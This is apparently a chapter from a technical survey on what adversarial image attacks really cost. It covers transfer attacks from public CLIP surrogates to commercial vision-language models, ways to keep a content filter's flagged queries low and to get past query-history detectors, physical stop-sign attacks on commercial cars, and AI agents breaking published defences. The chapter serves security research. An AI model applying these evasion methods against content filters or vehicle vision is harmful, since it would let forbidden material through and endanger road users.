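Attackers can avoid nearly all of the fixed computation by using public models that their publishers have already trained. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) lists the surrogates that five recent attacks on vision-language models use by default. Each attack uses between three and five downloadable models, mostly versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The name of one version indicates that it processed 12 billion training samples, about 100 times as many as a 90-epoch run on ImageNet. Using several surrogates adds computation to each attack, but the total is still tiny compared with training any of them. Over 40 steps, five networks of equal size take 400 forward passes, compared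 with 80 for a single network.

A free surrogate is useful only if its perturbations work on the target, and how often they do varies a great deal. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) attacked models that match photographs with captions. Perturbations made on one version of CLIP caused the wrong caption to rank first for 83.5% of attacked pictures on another version of CLIP, but for only 32.0% on ALBEF, a model with a different design. Perturbations made on ALBEF did so for 62.3% on the first CLIP model. Perturbations that transfer well from one model to another therefore may not transfer well in the opposite direction. The theory of transferable attacks doesn't establish whether a surrogate will work on a given target either, because it assumes attackers with far larger budgets.

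### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Commercial vision-language models are a hard test of transfer because their developers don't publish the weights or much about the models' design. However, many of these models are built on a pretrained image encoder such as CLIP, and Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that the models may inherit the encoder's weaknesses. Most of the recent tests use targeted attacks, which have to make the model describe the altered picture as a different picture chosen by the attacker. Jia and colleagues explain that this is harder than causing just any error, because the perturbation has to convey the same false content to models with different designs.

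Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, used public encoders to make targeted perturbations of up to 16/255. The attacks succeeded on 61% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Sol, 60% against GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. An earlier version of the method had reached 40%, 40% and 85%, respectively.

The success rate falls quickly as perturbations get smaller. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested an existing transfer method, FOA-Attack, on 100 pictures at three perturbation budgets. The table gives the method's targeted success rates in per cent.

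| ε | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| 8/255 | 66 | 42 | 5 |
| 16/255 | 92 | 84 | 20 |

The paper's own method reached 93%, 81% and 64% against the same three models. Neither method queries the target model while making the perturbation. An older query-based method in the comparison uses about 800 queries per picture.

These percentages are hard to compare across studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model in this table, but Zhao and colleagues succeeded far more often against its successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, than against GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Success rates also depend on how closely a description must match the attacker's chosen picture. Zhao and colleagues report that an earlier attack, M-Attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time on models like GPT-4o. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution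 Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* uses a stricter similarity threshold of 0.8 and reports that M-Attack succeeded only 22.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 2.1% on GPT-5.4. The paper's own, stronger attack reached 54.3% and 17.7% on the same models.

Attacks also remain harder to transfer to commercial models than between public ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes this to the larger difference between surrogate and target, so its commercial tests combined several surrogates and varied the input during the attack. The evidence shows that free surrogates often work at 16/255, but it gives much less reason to expect a precise false description at 4/255 or 8/255, the budgets researchers use to measure robust accuracy.

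### What a query costs

Suppose a labelling service charges $1.50 per 1,000 pictures. The totals below are proportional to this price.

| Task | Queries | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient, measured one pixel value at a time | 150,529 | $226 |
| Forty such gradients | 6.0 million | $9,032 |
| Boundary Attack in its original form | over 100,000 | over $150 |
| RayS, median on ResNet-50 at 8/255 | 328 | $0.49 |
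| DPAttack, average on commercial services | about 20 | $0.03 |
| Labels for distilling a surrogate | 10,000 | $15 |

The fee is much larger than the cost of the arithmetic. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs ResNet-50 at the speed assumed earlier, one forward pass costs about $0.00000018. The assumed fee is more than 8,000 times as high, but it also has to cover the rest of the service, and the operator may run a much larger model.

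An attacker with one picture still pays only a trivial fee for a modern attack. Fees are a bigger obstacle for researchers, who need many pictures to measure a success rate. Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack with only one other method on commercial services because of the expense. Debenedetti and colleagues note that expense also limited some earlier tests of commercial systems to three to five pictures.

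Query limits can rule out an attack even when the attacker has enough computing power for it. In October 2023, the social network X allowed 2,400 posts a day. If an attacker could query its picture filter only by posting, measuring a single gradient one value at a time would take 63 days from one account. A RayS attack of 328 queries would fit within one day's limit.

### Counting only the queries that get flagged

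Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for systems that look for forbidden content. Uploading an innocent photograph to a social network attracts no attention, but uploading one that the filter recognises as forbidden can lead to a suspension. They therefore write the attacker's cost as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

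where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much higher extra cost of one that the classifier puts in the forbidden category. They used the published rules of Facebook and X to estimate the difference. Facebook, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed albums of up to 1,000 photographs. They concluded that a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

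The existing attacks did poorly by this measure. At least half of their queries received the label that the attacker was trying to escape. For RayS on ImageNet, 244 of the 328 queries did. At seven violations per account, attacking one picture would use up 35 accounts.

If the boundary between the labels could be at any of 10,000 positions, a binary search finds it in about 14 queries, of which about half fall on the flagged side. An attacker who starts on the safe side and moves one position at a time triggers only one flag but needs up to 10,000 queries. Moving in steps of 100 until the first flag, then searching the last interval one position at a time, takes at most about 200 queries and triggers at most two flags. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the task to finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, when only a few eggs are available.

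Their modified RayS reduced the flagged queries on ImageNet from 244 to about 103 but added about 200 unflagged ones. That is 1.4 extra unflagged queries for each flag avoided, which is clearly worthwhile at their estimated costs. For HopSkipJump under the ℓ2 norm, the same approach added over a million unflagged queries to avoid about 340 flags, or roughly 3,300 for each flag. This is worthwhile only towards the upper end of the estimated range of costs, so they consider the ℓ2 attacks likely to be impractical against systems of this kind.

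They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another detector had classed as unsafe. The original attack took 225 queries to reach a median perturbation of 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The modified attack took 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. At seven violations per account, the original attack would need 25 accounts and the modified one 12. The perturbations were visible, and much larger than in the tests on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that the detector was harder to fool because it accepts only 8-bit pictures, so the search can't measure any change smaller than 1/255.

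An attacker who uses a downloaded surrogate triggers no flags while making the perturbation, but submitting one that fails to transfer may trigger a flag. With a success rate of 20%, an attacker would submit four failures on average for each success. Training a surrogate by distilling the target also produces flags, because the attacker needs the target's answers on forbidden pictures as well as permitted ones.

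### Defences that track query history

A service can also look for attacks in the pattern of queries. Most query-based attacks submit many slightly different versions of the same picture, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and comparing each new query with the earlier ones. The paper also introduced query blinding, in which an attacker tries to evade this check by transforming each picture before submitting it, so that the queries look less alike.

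The first version of this defense kept a separate history of queries for each account, so an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) uses one history for all users and compares short fingerprints of the images to save time. Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight completely stopped a wide range of standard attacks, even with query blinding. Its developers expected to clear the history once a day and calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest successful attack.

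Feng and colleagues then found a weakness in Blacklight and three other defences. Each time a defence rejects a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. The attacker can use these rejections to work out how different the queries must be, then continue with queries that are just different enough. With this change, the success rate of the best attacks rose from almost 0% to almost 100% against all four defences. For DPAttack, adding random noise was enough to get past Blacklight. In a test on an ImageNet classifier with a limit of 100 queries, the noise lowered the attack's detection rate from 76.5% to 0% and raised its success rate from 24.5% to 43%.

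Lee and colleagues' 2026 defence addresses both weaknesses. It compares randomly chosen parts of the pictures and keeps the choices secret, which makes the comparison harder to probe. It then checks whether the classifier's scores for similar pictures are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a pattern. Frames from a security camera also look alike, but Lee and colleagues expected the frames' scores not to follow such a pattern.

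Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each of several attacks among thousands of ordinary pictures and camera frames. On ImageNet, their defence detected nearly all of the attack queries, with an average false-alarm rate of 6%. The Blacklight defence, with its standard settings, detected 91% with a false-alarm rate of 42%, mostly because of the camera frames. When Lee and colleagues tried the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues against their own defence on 20 pictures from each of two datasets, no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. Without a defence, the same kinds of attack needed 20,000 to 35,000 queries. Checking each query takes about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

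This is good evidence that the defence works against long attacks, but Lee and colleagues did not test it against DPAttack. The defence needs at least 15 similar queries before it checks the scores, and on ImageNet it took up to 45 on average to identify an attack. DPAttack fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 39.5% of pictures within 20 queries, so some attacks might finish before the defence detected them.

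Making the defence more sensitive would catch shorter attacks but also flag more ordinary users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analysed this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) and derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these defences. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a service that handles a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. A query history also gives no warning of a transfer attack from a downloaded surrogate, because the finished picture may be the only query the attacker sends.

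## Physical conditions and expert labour

An attacker who submits a picture to an online service controls every pixel value that the classifier receives. A car's camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker can change only the objects in front of it, and has to print the change, put it in place and test it. Attacking a defended classifier can also require expert labour, because standard attacks may fail until a specialist works out why. FLOP counts leave out both the physical work and the specialist's time.

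### From a stored image to an object

The picture that reaches a car's classifier depends on the printer, the distance, the angle, the light, the camera and the software that crops and compresses the image. If the camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide is about 125 pixels wide at 10 metres but only 25 at 50 metres, where any detail smaller than 3 centimetres blends into its surroundings. Shade that halves the recorded brightness also halves the contrast of a printed pattern. A change of a few steps on the 0-to-255 scale is unlikely to survive these conditions.

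Physical attacks usually drop the limit ε on each pixel value and instead allow large, visible changes within a sticker or poster. Their success rates are not comparable with robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, because a person can see the pattern, even if it looks like graffiti or dirt.

### Averaging over simulated conditions

To find a pattern that works in many conditions, researchers simulate the conditions and optimise for all of them together. Let $r$ be a random combination of distance, angle, lighting and blur, and $r(x+\delta)$ the picture that results. The attack then follows the gradient of the average loss, which it estimates from $k$ random combinations:

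$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(\theta, r(x+\delta), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\delta L(\theta, r_i(x+\delta), y).$$

The technique is called expectation over transformation. As Tramèr and colleagues explain, researchers first proposed it for random changes to the input.

Suppose raising one pixel value changes the loss by +3 per unit in sunlight and by −5 in shade. An attack computed only from the sunlit picture would raise that value. An attack that covers both conditions would lower it, because the average change is −1. It gives up some strength in sunlight to avoid failing in the shade.

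Each step takes $2k$ forward passes instead of two, plus a little arithmetic for the simulation. The table applies this to the ResNet-50 from earlier sections, with illustrative numbers of steps and conditions.

| Steps | Conditions per step | Cost in forward passes | Training cost ÷ attack cost | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 4.3 million | 0.025 seconds |
| 40 | 100 | 8,000 | 43,000 | 2.5 seconds |
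| 1,000 | 100 | 200,000 | 1,700 | 1 minute |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 million | 17 | 1.8 hours |

Even the attack in the third row, which uses 2,500 times as much computation as an ordinary 40-step attack, needs far less than training does. Only an extremely thorough search comes close. The attacker also needs to do the computation only once, because one printed pattern can affect every car that passes it, but pays for printing and mounting again for each sign.

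### Early tests on stop signs

Stop signs were the usual target in early research. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes ShapeShifter, a 2018 attack that used expectation over transformation. In physical tests, a public object detector consistently misidentified the altered stop signs as other objects. An object detector finds and labels the objects in a scene, whereas a classifier labels the whole picture.

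*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The altered signs fooled it consistently in real driving conditions. Results like these attracted wide press coverage, but they rarely involved more than one vehicle.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used printed stickers or posters to hide a sign or make a false one appear. Only two of the six tested a commercial system. Each of those two used a single vehicle model, and one did not identify the model.

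### The test of four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues then ran a larger test of their own, presented at the security conference NDSS 2025. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They do not say which results came from which model. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs; one car recognised both.

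The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked on models other than those they were designed for. They generated patterns for each attack on each of two public detectors, used as surrogates, and tested them on the cars without access to the cars' software. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings of a car with a sign type gave 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each car started about 50 metres away and approached at 5 miles per hour, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed-limit sign. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

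| Attack | Success in the original paper on the model attacked (%) | Transfer to other models in the original paper (%) | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 63.5 | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 60.5 | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 98.8 | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The published rates did not predict which attack would succeed. FTE failed on all four cars, although it had by far the best published record, including a success against a commercial vehicle. RP2 had the worst record, but one of its patterns hid a stop sign from a recent car every time. For stop sign detection, the commercial system was easier to fool than the academic models.

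Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. Three runs per combination are also too few to distinguish an attack that never works from one that works occasionally.

### Why the academic results carried over poorly

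Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were keeping signs in memory, so they showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted to the missing sign after 60 seconds, whereas object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds. The researchers call this design spatial memorisation because the car discards a sign only after passing the sign's position.

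A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, since one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If the approach contains $m$ separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $f$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = f^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-f)^m.$$

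With $f$ = 50% and $m$ = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack 96.9%.

Academic papers usually averaged success over all distances, which conceals how much it varies with distance. When Wang and colleagues repeated RP2 against the detector it was designed for, it hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%. Allowing for memorisation reduced it to 6.6%, even though the attacker had the detector's weights.

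| Attack on a stop sign | Average over distances (%) | Allowing for memorisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, with the weights | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| SIB, with the weights | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| FTE, with the weights | 47.5 | 5.2 |
| All three, transferred to six other public models | 39.1 | 12.6 |

SIB also has a version that makes a false sign appear. Its transfer success rate, allowing for memorisation, was 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version. The researchers did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, so the low success rate on those cars is weak evidence of how well such attacks would work.

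Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. One of the four cars memorised no signs, yet all six hiding attacks on it failed. The attacks fooled only one car, which did memorise signs. Wang and colleagues describe memorisation as one potential major factor and leave the other causes open because they could not inspect the cars' software.

The adjusted percentages also depend on two uncertain assumptions. The formula treats each opportunity to detect the sign as independent, although a pattern that works in one frame is more likely to work in the next. It also uses the shortest time a car needs to memorise a sign, but the experiments showed only that one second is enough. At 30 miles per hour, an attack with a 90% chance of success at each opportunity would hide a sign over a 30-metre approach 79% of the time if memorising takes a second, but less than 1% of the time if it takes a twentieth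 of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range of times and over three common speeds.

The slow approach may have made the real cars harder to fool, because it gave them far more time to detect each sign than they would have had on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, compared with less than four seconds at 30.

### Later field results

Researchers have since reported physical attacks on many other parts of a vehicle's vision system. Gupta and Passerone's survey describes a 30 km/h speed-limit sign that a classifier read as 80 under altered lighting, sign patterns that cause errors only at night, and road markings that made a lane-centring system steer left. Attacks have also hidden pedestrians from infrared cameras and made detectors report objects that were not there.

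These results show that physical attacks are possible under a wide range of conditions, but most come from public models or equipment that the researchers built. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) used printed posters on the road to make a detector report objects that were not there, and trained that detector to suit its own camera and test site. The posters worked best at 9 to 10 metres. At shorter distances the camera might not capture the whole poster, and at longer distances the poster filled too little of the picture.

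Two studies from 2026 show how much the simulation matters. In *Beyond Crash*, a pattern on a phone screen changed the steering of a physical test vehicle as intended in both test environments. The paper attributes this partly to varying the brightness, contrast, scale and blur during optimisation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* tested disguised 1:18 scale model vehicles and reported success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of detectors. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the physical test sites.

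A detector's mistake may also have no effect on the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks caused more than 70% of detections to fail but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects, plans a route and controls the vehicle. Gupta and Passerone note that some manufacturers rely on cameras alone, while several robotaxi operators add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They rate the skill needed to attack a camera as low, since a printed pattern may be enough, and the skill needed to attack lidar as medium. They also describe attacks on systems that combine cameras with lidar, so adding lidar makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

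These tests take far more labour than computation. The one-minute optimisation in the table above costs about three cents at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a chip. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs with each sign, because someone had to change the sign and drive back to the start each time. They estimated that 30 runs each would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely. They also had to rebuild all three attacks with advice from the original researchers, none of whom had published their code.

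### Attacks tailored to a defence

Attacking a defended classifier often takes specialist labour, even when nothing has to be printed. For example, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences in 2020. For each one, they read the paper and the code, formed hypotheses about where the defence might fail, wrote a suitable loss function, chose a way to optimise it, and used each failed attempt to revise the attack.

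More computation would not have replaced the expert work of adapting attacks to each defence. Developers had often tested a new defence with an attack tailored to an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues attributed these weak evaluations to the developers' methods. They needed no new techniques to break the defences, and in most cases reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to that of an undefended one.

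One recurring fault was a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose an altered picture has to fool a classifier and get past a detector of altered pictures, and each test gives a score that must be above zero. If the attack maximises the sum of the two scores, a picture scoring 10 and −1 ranks higher than one scoring 1 and 1, because the sums are 9 and 2, even though only the second picture passes both tests. Even a perfect optimiser with unlimited steps would make this mistake. Maximising the lower of the two scores would avoid it.

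Other defences had many parts, but only one or two of them mattered, and a specialist who identified those could attack them alone. Many papers also claimed that their method worked better when combined with adversarial training, but several combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack used in training was too weak to find good perturbations.

### Whether AI agents can do the specialist's work

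*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without human help. A model working as an agent could read files and write and run code. It received each defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to perturb the pictures by no more than a fixed amount, which was 8/255 for photographs. The researchers counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed pictures fell below half of its accuracy on the untouched ones.

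To assemble the test, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get the vast majority to run after a few hours of work on each. They kept 51 implementations from 46 papers and added 24 simplified versions of known defences from a course for people learning to test robustness.

In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences, and a different agent broke 75% of the simplified ones. The July 2025 conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has higher scores.

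| Agent | Real defences broken (%) | Simplified defences broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Best combination of agents, July 2025 | 37 | 87 |

Much of the difficulty came from old research code. The March agents worked in four stages: run the defended classifier, make it possible to compute gradients through it, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 real defences. In 20 it never got the classifier running in the required form, and in nine more it could not compute gradients. It failed at FGSM in another nine and at PGD in two. None of the March agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. Excluding those defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 31%.

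The later failures involved the judgement that Tramèr and colleagues describe. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent could take steps along them but never identified a correct remedy. Giving agents the paper that described a successful attack on the defence did not help much, which suggests that the scores do not come from memorised attacks.

These scores are too old to describe current agents. The benchmark's public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scores for 2026 models do not appear to be public. Results on related tasks suggest that current agents are much more capable. In *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests attacks on ordinary software, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, with two hours allowed per task and standard protections turned off. In *Claudini*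 (2026), agents designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The 2020 view that nobody could automate tailored attacks is therefore no longer correct in general, although neither result measures how many image defences a current agent would break.

### The price of expertise

Suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs 20 hours to break a defence, or $2,000 in total. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 takes about 30 hours on one chip, or $60 at the assumed rent. The attack's labour then costs more than 30 times as much as the training computation, although the attack uses only a tiny fraction of that computation. This comparison leaves out the developer's labour, but it shows that the ratio of attack FLOP to training FLOP can be a poor guide to the expense of attacking a small, unusual defence.

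An AI agent reduces this expense only as far as it succeeds. The March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If an attacker tries an agent first, at a cost of $c$, and hires a specialist at a cost of $H$ whenever it fails, the expected cost is

$$c + (1-p)H,$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. With $p$ = 21% and $c$ = $3.74, this is about $1,584, a saving of only a fifth. At 90% it would be about $204. The real saving is probably smaller, because agents tend to break the defences that a specialist would also find easy.

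The specialist's fee is also a fixed cost, because an attack that breaks a defence usually works on many pictures and can be adapted to other systems that use the same defence. Tramèr and colleagues published the code for all of their attacks, so later attackers of those thirteen defences can start from a working example.

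## What cheap attacks imply for the threat model of a deployed vision system

Attacking one picture takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, and published code reduces the labour. Whether a deployed vision system is in danger also depends on who might attack it, what they want and how else they could get it. Security engineers set out their assumptions about these factors in a threat model.

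### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and budget. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals into three kinds: disrupting a system so that others can't use it, making it give wrong outputs, and extracting private information about the model or its training data. An adversarial perturbation serves the second goal.

An attacker's capabilities are what they can control or reach, such as the training data, the source code, the inputs to the finished model or a service that answers queries. Perturbing a picture requires control of the input. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box, with "grey-box" in between.

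Researchers use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from published papers. The white-box attacker has the training data in one paper but not in another. One black-box attacker has no data for building a surrogate, while another already has trained models for the same task. A threat model is therefore clearer if it lists exactly what the attacker has.

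The attacker's budget here means money, time and labour, not the perturbation budget ε. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no separate category for this budget, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a threat model should include the resources needed for both attack and defence. Among 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, they found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

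A threat model also has to specify which inputs the attacker may submit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguished five cases and looked for a realistic example of each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
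| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and a guard |
| Any input that carries certain content | An advertisement sent as an image to get past a spam filter |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most research on defences uses a small ε, which is closest to the first row. Real attackers often have more freedom, and they can still use small changes if those work. Low robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore a warning sign for a system whose attackers control the pixels, but high robust accuracy doesn't show that the system is safe.

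### Five premises

The argument from cheap attacks to systems at risk needs all of the following to be true of the same attacker and the same system:

1. The attacker has the weights or a good substitute.
2. The attacker can afford the computation.
3. The perturbation reaches the classifier intact.
4. A wrong label gives the attacker something of value.
5. No simpler method would do the job.

### Access to the model

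Operators often keep their weights secret, and some systems reveal very little to outsiders. Facebook's spam detector, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. Its response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not know which message caused it, or even that a classifier was involved. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, which aren't designed for outsiders to query. Even where outsiders can send queries, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on commercial cloud services work less well than research papers suggest, and attributed this to common mistakes in how researchers test them.

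An attacker doesn't need the target's weights. Perturbations made on free public models often transfer, and the best attacks that see only the predicted label need just dozens of queries for many pictures. Someone who buys a device that runs its classifier locally can also try to extract the weights from it. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who got past a commercial email filter by training their own copy of its model and using what they learned from the copy. It is therefore realistic to assume that attackers have access to a service that labels uploads immediately, but much less so for a hidden classifier with delayed responses.

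### Computation and labour

Almost anyone can afford the computation for an attack, but this arguably matters little because computation is such a small part of the total cost. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Saving queries can evidently take a lot of time, so a query count can be a misleading measure of an attacker's effort.

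Labour is largely a fixed cost, though, and AI agents can now do some of the work, so this obstacle is shrinking.

### Delivery

Perturbations often fail in the physical world, as they did in 28 of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars. Online systems can also stop an attack before it reaches the main classifier. At Facebook, the first layers are meant to block attacks that depend on volume, such as those that send many queries.

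An attacker who uploads a file has far more control over the input than one who attacks physically. The service may resize or compress the picture, but the attacker can include those steps in the optimisation. Even for physical attacks, a low average success rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the attacker needs only one reliable pattern and can reuse it.

### The value of a wrong label

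Many wrong labels do not help an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues consider a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. A person can review the photograph, so the misreading may only guarantee that review. Similarly, an attacker might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but the fraud fails once a bank teller compares the picture of the cheque with the transaction. The bank may reverse the payment sooner than it would with an ordinary forgery.

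An attacker can gain a great deal from a wrong answer when it releases money or access and nobody checks it afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several US states used for unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had got fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These cases leave little doubt that people will attack a vision system for money. But the man in New Jersey used wigs, and the earlier attempts involved masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

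### Simpler methods

The most serious problem for the argument is that attackers have simpler methods. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. A driver can hide a licence plate behind a retractable cover or fake mud. Someone who has to get past a guard as well as a face-recognition camera is better off with a good prosthetic disguise than with patterned glasses, which fool only the camera.

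An attacker who can use any picture may not need to change it at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training has made ResNet-50 easier to fool this way. The most robust ResNet-50 in the RobustBench tables mislabels 36% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the attack takes 2.8 attempts on average, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary ResNet-50, which mislabels 23%.

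Robustness within ε also gives little protection against crude changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand ε = 0.3. When they changed background pixels freely but left the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Lines drawn across the image at random angles fooled it after a median of six queries, and this attack needed no access to the weights or training data.

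Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also studied web pages that were hard for a commercial phishing detector to classify, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that 100 of 4,600 such pages were adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

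Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagreed with part of its argument. He wrote that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. FGSM picks one altered picture out of a vast number of possible ones, and on most undefended models that picture is very likely to cause an error. This reliability matters most to an attacker who has to get one particular picture past a filter and can't wait for an accidental mistake. Goodfellow therefore recommended choosing a classifier for the conditions it will face. In one comparison in the paper, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

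The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. A mislabelled picture doesn't show how someone made it, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense* (2026) repeats that no concrete evidence exists of such attacks on intrusion detectors, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new search. Simple tricks may also be common because they still work. If operators block them, gradient-based attacks will become relatively more attractive.

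### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used plain repeating patterns to make stereo cameras miscalculate distance, without any adversarial machine learning.

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted sideways. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the two lenses and $s$ the shift in pixels, the depth is

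$$Z = \frac{fB}{s}.$$

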